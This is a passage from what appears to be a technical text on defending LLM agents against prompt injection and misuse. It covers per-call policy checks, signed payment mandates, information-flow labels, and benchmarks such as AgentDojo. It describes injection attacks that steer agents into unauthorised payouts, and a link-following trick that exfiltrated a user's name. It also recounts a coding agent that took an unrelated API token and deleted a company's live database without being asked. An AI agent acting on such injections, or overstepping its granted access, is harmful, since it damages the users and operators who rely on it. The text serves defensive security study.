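In the earlier example, a tool changes the bank account that receives a shop's earnings. The shop's agent is supposed to have this tool, and the attacker's account number has the right format, so a program that checks only those two things will allow the change.

In a preprint, Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of which tools an agent can see "capability gating" (not Hardy's sense of capability) and argues that developers often mistake it for authorization. Mellafe Zuvic audited three public software kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of them, by default, checks the values in a call before running the tool and refuses when in doubt.

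- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the format of the arguments and then run it. A developer can add human approval, but it is not the default.
- LlamaIndex looks up the name and passes the model's arguments to the tool. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message, and nobody gets a security alert.
- Stripe's toolkit lets the developer restrict the available actions and use a key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

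The audit covers specific versions of public code, but not the internals of Stripe's remote tool server. Its finding is that the kits leave this check to the developer, not that they have a bug. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal code changed the payout account to the attacker's.

### One refund through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy is ScopeGate, an ordinary program that allows or refuses each call the model proposes. Suppose the shop's operator lets the agent issue refunds of up to €100 to a list of verified destinations. The operator also requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. The model proposes a €60 refund to a destination on the list.

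| Stage | This refund | A call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy list the tool? | Yes, `issue_refund` is there | A call to a tool the operator never listed |
| Is each restricted value on its list? | Yes, the destination is | A refund to the attacker's account |
| Is the amount a finite number from zero to the ceiling? | Yes, 60 is below 100 | A refund of €5,000 |
| Has the application supplied an idempotency key? | Yes | A repeated call with no key |
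| Did everything pass without an error? | Yes, so ScopeGate allows it | A malformed call that causes an error |

The third stage was reworded because an earlier version, which refused amounts greater than the ceiling, let through a test call with the amount "NaN". This value means "not a number" and is not greater than anything. The fourth stage checks only that a key is present, so the payment service still has to check whether that key has been used before.

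ScopeGate would also allow a €60 refund that nobody had asked for, as long as the destination was on the list. The operator's rules make P smaller, but they don't include the user's request.

### How strong are ScopeGate's results?

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared ways around ScopeGate's check, including look-alike characters, invisible spaces and wrong data types. The current version allowed none of them. A language model then attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

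In some of the tests, models attempted misuse that the check had to block. One test used a copy of a payment agent and an injection that resembled a routine message from the finance department. Two of the low-cost models that had done badly in the 27-model sweep attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt.

These tests are small, use mock payments, and come from the tool's own author. Ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate the rate of false refusals reliably, because a check that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still let all ten through about 6% of the time. The zeros for attacks are not very surprising, since a program that compares an account number with a short list should refuse any number not on it. The tests are useful for finding loopholes like the one with NaN, but they do not measure how often a real operator's list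 would be out of date.

### Who writes the rules?

The operator has to keep the list of verified accounts out of the model's reach, as the discussion of capabilities explained. Mellafe Zuvic extends this to the whole policy and requires that no part of it come from a model's output, even indirectly, or change during a conversation. This rules out drawing the verified accounts from a supplier database that the agent also maintains, because an injection could make the agent add an account on Monday and pay it on Tuesday.

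A fixed policy cannot adapt to what the user has asked for. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a general-purpose assistant. Sending money is right when the user asks it to make a refund, but theft when the user asks it to summarize the inbox. A policy written in advance has to permit payments in both cases or in neither.

Google's Sapien system has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model's only inputs are the user's prompt and the tools' documentation, and it writes the policy before the agent reads any emails or web pages. This breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule as written but keeps its main purpose, since an outsider who sends an email cannot influence the policy.

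The model can still write a bad policy. In one test, its policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. In another, its policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed "London Luxury", which blocked legitimate work.

Some requests also require outside text to shape the policy. If the user says "do the tasks on my TODO list", Sapien writes rules for those tasks after the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list can add permissions. Sapien also relies on tools behaving as their documentation describes. A malicious tool server supplies its own documentation, so it might mislead the policy writer as well as the agent.

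### Where must the check sit?

Mellafe Zuvic suggests three places for ScopeGate: inside the agent application, in a proxy on the same machine, or at a central gateway. The preprint treats them as equally secure if every call with side effects passes through the check. That is reasonable if, as the preprint assumes, the attacker can't alter the tools.

Checking each tool call fails for a server like postmark-mcp, where only a check on the finished request would have worked. That check must sit between the tool server and the remote service, decrypt the request, and understand the service's API. The tool server must have no other network access. It is safer for the checking program to hold the token and add it just before sending the request, because a malicious server with the token could pass it to someone who calls the service from another machine.

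None of this is possible when someone else hosts the tool server. The user's checking program can then inspect the call to the server but not the request the server sends out, which only the remote service can check.

A defender of sandboxing could reply that this design is a sandbox whose only exit is a checking broker, and that such a sandbox does solve the problem. This is partly right, because without the sandbox a compromised program could open its own connection and avoid the broker's checks.

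The broker that checks each tool call decides whether to allow it, and it needs rules about payees, amounts and recipients that a file or network boundary does not contain. If those rules allow a harmful call, even the strongest sandbox will pass it to the broker, which will forward it. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested a brokered sandbox for coding agents against 74 attacks, and the two that succeeded both sent data to an endpoint the policy allowed.

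### Payees that nobody can list in advance

If a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", nobody can put the payee on a list beforehand, because the agent has to find out who it is from the user's transactions.

Sapien handles this by storing the results of earlier calls. Its policy for this request would first allow only a call that lists the transactions, then allow a payment whose recipient and amount appear in last week's results. An injection could still lead the agent to propose a payment to the attacker's account, but the policy would block it because the account would not be in the results.

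Such a rule should take the recipient and the amount from the same transaction. Otherwise, an attacker who had sent the user one cent could receive a "refund" of the thousand euros that somebody else had sent.

*MetaPermit* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the agent needs the transfer tool to make a refund and an attacker uses an injection to try to make it send 0.01 to another account with the same tool. The policy allows the refund but refuses the other transfer because its inputs do not match the user's request. Here a language model infers the attributes the policy relies on, so the decision is less predictable than one based on comparison with a stored transaction.

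Checking the payee against a document doesn't help if the attacker wrote the document. If the user asks the agent to pay a forged invoice, the account number in the tool call will match the one on the invoice. A list of known suppliers' accounts would catch the forgery, but it would also block the first payment to a real new supplier.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools that a model also wrote for each task. AgentDojo consists of short tasks, while Toolathlon has longer ones with many more tools.

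| Test | Attacks blocked by a tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The Toolathlon figures are more relevant here because the researchers designed those attacks to use the tools and data that the task needed. Checking arguments against earlier results at least roughly doubled the protection, but more than a third of the attacks in the largest Toolathlon test remained possible.

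Sapien made agents only slightly less useful. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy took time. For every agent in the comparison, the researchers also had to switch off a tool that runs arbitrary Python code. A call to such a tool contains a whole program, and no simple check on its argument can establish what the program will do.

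### Does a signed purchase show the user's consent?

Payment companies have a version of this problem, since a merchant can't tell whether the user wanted an agent's order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses it with mandates, signed statements of what the user has authorised. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops sign-in standards, announced that it would build standards for agent payments from AP2 and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent.

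AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes two situations. If the user is present, a purchase goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the checkout to the user, who approves it.
3. This produces one signed mandate for the merchant and another for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the merchant's checkout.
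4. The merchant and the payment companies verify the mandates with ordinary, deterministic code. An agent that tries to use the approval for a different cart fails because the hash no longer matches.

A user who will be away signs limits in advance, and the agent later signs the particular purchase with its own key. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible limits, which include a set of allowed payees, a range for the amount and a total budget. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the limits that apply to them.

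This is per-call authorization with two advantages over ScopeGate. The user signs the policy, and the check happens at the other end of the transaction, where neither a misled agent nor a malicious tool server can skip it. A payment to an attacker's account should fail if the user has named the allowed payees.

Implementations may fall short of this. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in version 0.2 of AP2 and says that the specification leaves limits on payees unenforced. The second claim looks too strong, because AP2 requires the company that supplies the payment credential to check a payment against every limit in the mandate. The sample code examined in the paper may still omit this check.

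One of AP2's rules also depends on the agent's good behaviour. An agent must not present a second set of advance limits until it receives a rejection for the first, so that it cannot use one authorisation for several purchases. But AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a misled agent might ignore the rule. The companies that verify mandates therefore need their own record of the purchases already made under each one.

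Even a perfect signature proves only that the user approved the purchase, or the limits on it. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on an earlier version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a merchant hid an instruction in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. The mandates were valid throughout, including in the six trials where the choice clearly contradicted the user's stated preferences.

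That experiment used one request and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old. The harm was also modest, because a user who is present sees the product and price before signing, though not the better shoes that the agent ranked lower. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats, rates eight of them as high in at least one set-up, and reaches the same conclusion about version 0.2. A valid signature does not show that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated what the agent read beforehand. When the user is away, nobody sees the choice, so only the limits constrain what the agent buys.

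### Free text

A program can check whether an account number is on a list much more easily than it can check whether a paragraph is true or contains a reworded secret.

About 82% of the attacks that Sapien missed on AgentDojo, and 84% of those it missed on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of some text or data. In one Toolathlon attack, an agent compiling interview feedback changes a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. It uses the right tool and writes to the right file. The false comment on a GitHub issue is the same kind of misuse.

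The AgentDojo figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. More than a third of the successful attacks had the same goal, which was to make the agent say a particular sentence in its final answer. Saying a sentence involves no tool call, so no check on calls could stop it.

Sapien can use a second model to check something narrow, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a certain document. An attacker might fool that model too, and Tiffany and colleagues assumed in their security tests that this always happened. But the second model can only add a restriction. If its answer is wrong, the email may be false, but it still goes to the one address that the rest of the policy permits.

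### Permitted calls that add up to harm

If each refund is capped at €100, a misled agent could still issue ten refunds of €90, each with its own idempotency key. The obvious fix is to keep a running total. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works in a similar case, where an agent running the small model Qwen3-30B shared information from a calendar. Each call was acceptable on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited amount of disclosure overall.

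| Guard | Runs in which the agent disclosed too much |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the stated purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up what the agent has disclosed so far | 0 of 60 |

The guard with the running total blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of this risk depends on the model. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also tested workflows in which plausible actions become unsafe in combination, and concludes that a policy has to account for the combination.

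Pandey and colleagues then describe a violation that no running total can catch. A scheduling assistant may tell others when the user is free but not why the user is busy. The user might have the same free slots in two different weeks. In the first week, one busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, that busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but together they show that the offer depends on the secret, so someone who knows the pattern could infer the interview from the offer.

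The rule that the assistant breaks concerns pairs of runs. Let q be the request, h the private information the assistant can see, D(h) the part of h that may affect what it discloses, and o what it discloses. For any two runs,

if q₁ = q₂ and D(h₁) = D(h₂), then o₁ = o₂.

A single run always satisfies this rule, because it can only be compared with itself. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation, however capable it is. When Pandey and colleagues showed the individual steps to nine language models, eight never blocked a step in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked steps about as rarely as it did in harmless runs. When the models were shown both runs side by side, eight detected the problem every time and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials.

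The proof does not show that such leaks are common. The researchers looked for one in 80 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none. A preference for slot 11 could be a harmless way of breaking a tie or could be caused by an injection, and a check on each call cannot tell which.

A designer who worries about this can compare runs, or block every offer made after the assistant has read the private reasons and accept the false alarms. Withholding the reasons is simpler. If the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy", the assistant can't let the interview affect its offer, but it also can't suggest moving a less important meeting.

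## Can tracking where data came from stop misuse?

A system that records who wrote each piece of data can refuse a tool call because of where its contents came from, even if the tool, token and arguments all look acceptable. This can stop most attacks in which an outsider's text determines the agent's next action or the recipient of its data. But it also prevents the agent from doing some of the work people want, since many tasks consist of acting on what outsiders write. Knowing who wrote a text also doesn't establish whether it is true.

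### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three things at once:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control; and
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry stolen data.

In the Invariant Labs demonstration, GitHub's tool server alone supplied the untrusted content, the private data and a way to send that data out. Removing any one of these blocks the leak, because the attacker needs the first to instruct the agent, the second to have something to steal, and the third to receive it.

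In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a running collection of notes, Willison recommends removing the agent's means of sending data out, because this usually reduces its usefulness the least. One note concerns the tool server of Supabase, a database company. Researchers described how an attacker's support ticket could make a coding agent copy credentials from a private table into the ticket, where the attacker could read them. Supabase recommends a read-only setting, which stops the agent from writing to the ticket.

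It is hard to find every way data can get out, though. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, and when the user opened the message, loading the images could send data to an attacker.

Anthropic's test results suggest that a coding agent might be able to keep all three. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software approves or blocks actions for the user. Anthropic had commissioned another company to run the test. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when a project's instructions present the installation as a normal part of running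 its tests.

The trifecta describes data theft. To delete a repository or make a payment, an attacker needs only text that the agent reads and a tool that can do the damage. An agent with no access to private data could still delete a public repository, so removing one part of the trifecta may do nothing to prevent destruction.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers destruction as well. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

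- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Deletions and payments both change state, so they fall under [C]. Meta borrowed the name from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser against combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's example is an agent that manages email. A designer could keep it within the rule by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, giving it no sensitive data, or having a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

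The rule is less clear for an agent that sorts public issues and can also delete the public repository. The agent has [A] and [C], but whether it has [B] depends on whether the repository counts as a sensitive system. If the designer considers only private data, the rule permits the agent to read hostile issues and delete the repository unsupervised. It would be safer to count anything the owner cannot risk losing as sensitive.

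Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For instance, it could search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web would still be in the model's context and could lead the agent to delete files in those systems, so the agent should also lose the ability to change them.

### Privileges that fall to the writer's

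Under the rule from Willison and Bista's discussion, an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. This distinguishes between writers more finely than Meta's rule. The agent could still do whatever a colleague can do after reading that colleague's issue, but it could no longer add labels after reading an outsider's. Meta's rule would let it add them as long as it had no access to anything sensitive.

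The idea resembles Biba's 1977 policy that any program that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies this policy to the memory of AI agents. When an agent derives a new note from several stored ones, the new note takes the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise that authority.

### Two labels on each piece of data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as programs copy and combine it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. The secrecy label can be a list of the people who may read the data. In its simplest form, the trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted".

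When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result's labels keep the restrictions from both. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

Suppose the developer's agent reads an outsider's public issue and then a file from the private repository, which only the developer can read. Writing each label as a pair of trust and permitted readers, the agent's context changes as follows:

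1. The developer's request: (trusted, everyone)
2. After the public issue: (untrusted, everyone)
3. After the private file: (untrusted, developer only)

Reading the trusted file does not make the issue more trustworthy. Nobody can reliably determine which text influenced a model's output, so the simplest version of this design gives every output the label of the whole context.

Costa and colleagues give two rules that software can check before each call. The trust rule permits a consequential action only if its label is trusted. The secrecy rule permits a call to send data to a destination only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data. If C is the set of people who can read the destination and S is the set permitted to read the data, this means

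C ⊆ S.

Here is how the two rules apply to calls the agent might make after step 3, assuming the policy counts every write as consequential.

| Later call | Trust rule | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the private file into the public repository | Refuses | Refuses, because everyone could read it |
| Add a label to the public issue | Refuses | Refuses, because everyone could see the label |
| Change a file in the private repository | Refuses | Allows, because only the developer can read it |
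| Delete the private repository | Refuses | Allows, because it sends nothing to anyone else |
| Answer the developer | Allows, because FIDES does not treat an answer as consequential | Allows |

The secrecy rule alone would stop the leak but let an injection delete the repository. It would also block the agent from publishing a private module when the developer wanted it to. The trust rule alone would allow this as long as the agent had read nothing from outsiders, since the developer presumably intended it.

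The trust rule also stops the agent from labeling an issue after reading it, which is the job the developer asked for. A policy could exempt labeling, but a better solution is to keep the issue's text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

### One repository per session

Invariant Labs suggests a rule that doesn't require labeling data. A program outside the model compares the owner and repository name in each GitHub call with those in earlier calls, and reports a violation if they differ. After reading the public issue, the agent cannot open the private repository, which stops the leak before the model sees any private data.

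This rule is much easier to set up than full information-flow control, and the agent can still label issues. But it would block the developer's request to publish a private module, because that involves two repositories. It also allows false comments and deletions within one repository. And a tool that searches all repositories might have no repository name to compare.

The rule also resets with each session. If the agent saved an injected instruction in its long-term memory while sorting public issues, it could follow that instruction the next day in a session on the private repository. The rule would keep the agent from publishing the code through GitHub, but not from damaging the code.

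### Plans that outsiders cannot change

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that apply a similar principle, which is that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
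| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading outside data | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The values the second model extracts |
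| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The query |

Unlike the others, context minimisation is meant to limit injections in the user's own prompt, for example when a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

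CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, and gives his address. The request then goes through three stages:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program. The program reads the calendar, has another model format the entries and emails the result to John.
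2. The program runs and passes the calendar entries to the second model, which has no tools. The model that wrote the program never sees the entries.
3. An interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, keeps a record of where each value came from. Before the email goes out, it checks that record against a policy. John's address came from the user, so the policy can allow it. If the address had come from a calendar entry, the policy could refuse.

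The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes this as separating control flow (which steps run) from data flow (what the steps work on). A hostile calendar entry cannot add a second email or change the recipient, even if it completely fools the second model. It can still change the body of the email, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out.

This fixes much of the confused deputy problem. Hardy's compiler needed someone to decide which authority each operation should use before any hostile input arrived. In CaMeL, the first model makes this decision in code it writes from the user's request alone. The model can still misunderstand the request, but an outsider has had no chance to influence the decision.

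### How FIDES lets the agent see a little

FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls, but lets that model plan as it goes instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

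Sometimes the next step depends on those contents. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES can handle this as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails, which FIDES hides in a variable.
2. A separate model without tools reads them and answers only "yes" or "no".
3. The main model sees the answer. If it is "yes", it asks the separate model to extract the details of the meeting into another hidden variable.
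4. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker's email could cause a false "yes" or put false details in the event, but it could not pass the main model an instruction to forward the inbox. The policy has to make an exception for the yes-or-no answer, even though it still comes from an untrusted source.

The same method would let an agent sort issues. A separate model could read each issue and choose "bug", "question" or "feature request", and the main model would apply that label. At worst, an outsider could cause it to apply the wrong one. Rajani and colleagues' "endorsement" would then need to cover only the choice among three labels, instead of exempting a whole run of the agent from their definition.

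However, short answers can add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so a policy that lets an agent release such answers about secret data should also limit their number.

### AgentDojo and the cost of the checks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated tasks to measure how useful an agent is and how well it resists injections. The original version has 97 user tasks across office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900.

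In one banking test, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while injected text tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user or the attacker succeeded, because the injection might also affect a model acting as judge.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, then how many injections succeeded in separate runs with attacks.

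| | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the simple agent completed 84.3% of tasks without checks and 41.9% with them. FIDES completed 50.0%, so hiding data recovered only part of the loss. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o, which often mishandled the variables. This was largely why FIDES did badly on travel tasks, where switching to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised the completion rate from 41% to 68%. Current models might do better still, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

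Without the checks, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because the main model could open a hidden variable and follow the instructions in it. A simpler defence, which asked the model at the start to select the tools it needed, let 20 through. The checks therefore bring the number of successful injections down to zero, and the variables mainly reduce the checks' drawbacks.

That zero is strong evidence about the attacks the policy covers, but the test favoured FIDES in two ways. First, Costa and colleagues marked every kind of field that AgentDojo's attacks used as untrusted, so no injection could arrive with a trusted label. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attackers could reach. Second, AgentDojo's code counted three successful attacks on FIDES in Slack, which Costa and colleagues reclassified by hand. Across the study, they reclassified results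 for reasons such as the policy allowing the action or the attack changing only some text. An organisation worried about false messages might count those attacks as successes.

### Newer systems and the leaks they address

Labels on single values miss information that the agent reveals through its choices. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by the researcher Ayush Paul on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. To prevent leaks, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search or an earlier page had supplied. Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. The site had supplied every address, but Claude's choices among them revealed the name. The same method revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following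 links in the pages it fetches.

FIDES's formal guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a formal language for agents with a guarantee that does cover these inferences. It warns that attackers can make such leaks efficient, as Paul's attack illustrates.

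Other systems are less restrictive. In the dual LLM pattern, a model that reads untrusted text has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model keep its tools, but records the source of what it has read and restricts its later tool calls based on that source. For example, after the model reads a page from a suspicious site, it can no longer write anywhere that requires the user's authority.

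*Kairos* (2026) puts the check at the boundary between the agent and the outside world. Its monitor can observe what the agent reads and does, but not how the model uses what it reads to choose its actions. The monitor therefore keeps a list of values that have arrived from trusted sources, and can check whether, for example, an account number in a payment is on it. It blocks actions that the policy forbids, allows those it can verify and defers the rest. Checking against the list should work well for account numbers, which the agent normally copies exactly, and less well for sentences that it rewrites.

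The FlowSeal system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps a list of the private records an agent has read. Before the agent sends a message, a second model checks the message against those records for paraphrases or coded references. FlowSeal's code guarantees that this check runs, but the model's verdict can be wrong.

Tracking is also harder in long conversations, because agents often summarise earlier messages to save space and can lose track of who wrote what. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) studies this setting. If a summary includes an outsider's message without a label showing who wrote it, later checks may treat the outsider's words as the user's.

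### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as "data dependent", meaning that the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent finds. The share exceeds 40% in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the agent from scheduling a payment after reading such a file, and Costa and colleagues count this as a failure that occurs "as intended".

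The software is meant to refuse the payment because it cannot tell a landlord's genuine notice of a rent increase from a forged one. It can record only that neither came from the user. A bank customer who wants an agent to handle such letters must either trust the source or approve the payment personally.

Restricting the separate model to a short list of answers helps when the designer can foresee the choices, such as which labels an issue might get. It helps much less with the earlier task of fixing a bug described in an issue, because the agent has to write new code based on what the outsider wrote.

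### Labels that spread

Strict labels also tend to accumulate. Each document an agent reads can shorten the list of people who may see the agent's output, and a single untrusted message makes everything after it untrusted. In one Slack task, the agent asked for a list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. The list made the context less trusted, and the agent failed the task.

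Hiding data in variables slows this down. Costa and colleagues mention, but do not test, another method, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and has the model answer again using only those. The other messages' labels then no longer apply, but this helps only if the answer does not depend on an untrusted message.

Memory makes the problem last longer. Under *ClawMMU*'s rule, a note that combines a user's preferences with an outsider's email stays untrusted until the owner decides otherwise. This is a sensible default, but an agent that runs for months may collect many such notes, and someone has to review any it needs for consequential work.

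### Who writes the labels and policies?

Someone has to decide which data is secret, which sources deserve trust and which actions count as consequential. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this an unsolved problem. A conventional program's developer knows what access it needs, but the only person available to decide this for a general-purpose agent may be a user with no security training. The paper suggests inferring policies from the user's prompt or having a company's administrators write them.

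Some labels are easy to derive. An email's permitted readers can be its sender and recipients, and mail servers can often authenticate the sender's domain. But a genuine address does not make a message safe, because an honest colleague may forward an attacker's document.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* adds that these designs are poorly suited to agents that operate a browser, computer or phone. A policy can refer to a call named `delete_repository`, which has a clear meaning, but a click at some position on the screen might delete a repository or open a menu. A screenshot can also show the user's own text beside an outsider's comment, with no marked boundary between them.

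### False content and dishonest tools

An outsider can do harm by feeding the agent false data, without giving it any instructions. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) treats this "data injection" as a separate attack from prompt injection. With the forged invoice mentioned earlier, for example, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still act on false data.

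In the same way, a hostile email could make the separate model in FIDES return an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the message's contents to be trusted too. That policy would also stop the agent from sending any summary of an outsider's email.

Hiding data can contribute to a bad decision. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, which outsiders can write. The model judged one payment suspicious only because it was large, and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed the change because the model had relied only on trusted data, even though that data was incomplete.

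A dishonest tool server is harder to deal with, because FIDES relies on accurate tool descriptions. If an agent using postmark-mcp had emailed a trusted text to an address the user supplied, both rules would have allowed the call. The server would then have added its hidden recipient where the labels no longer applied. A dishonest server could also return an attacker's text in a field that the company had marked as trusted. Treating everything from that server as untrusted would protect the agent's later decisions but would not reveal what the server had done with the email.

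## What protects against permitted actions that are mistakes?

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, while working on an unrelated task. Neither of the two published accounts mentions any text from an outsider, so tracking where data came from would probably not have prevented the deletion.

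A person who reviews each action can catch some mistakes, but people approve most of the requests they see. Delaying a deletion so that somebody can cancel it is more reliable. Delays help less with payments, and they cannot retrieve data that has already leaked.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud-hosting company. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

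1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them.
2. It found credentials that did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
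4. It used the token to send Railway one deletion request. The volume held the live data, and Railway deleted it at once.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, but the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars the next day. Crane spent that day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full.

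In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had asked it to delete a database. The two accounts differ on tokens and backups.

Crane says that every Railway token gave full access and that users had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed. An account token covers everything the user can reach, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or one environment within it. Railway also supports OAuth. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

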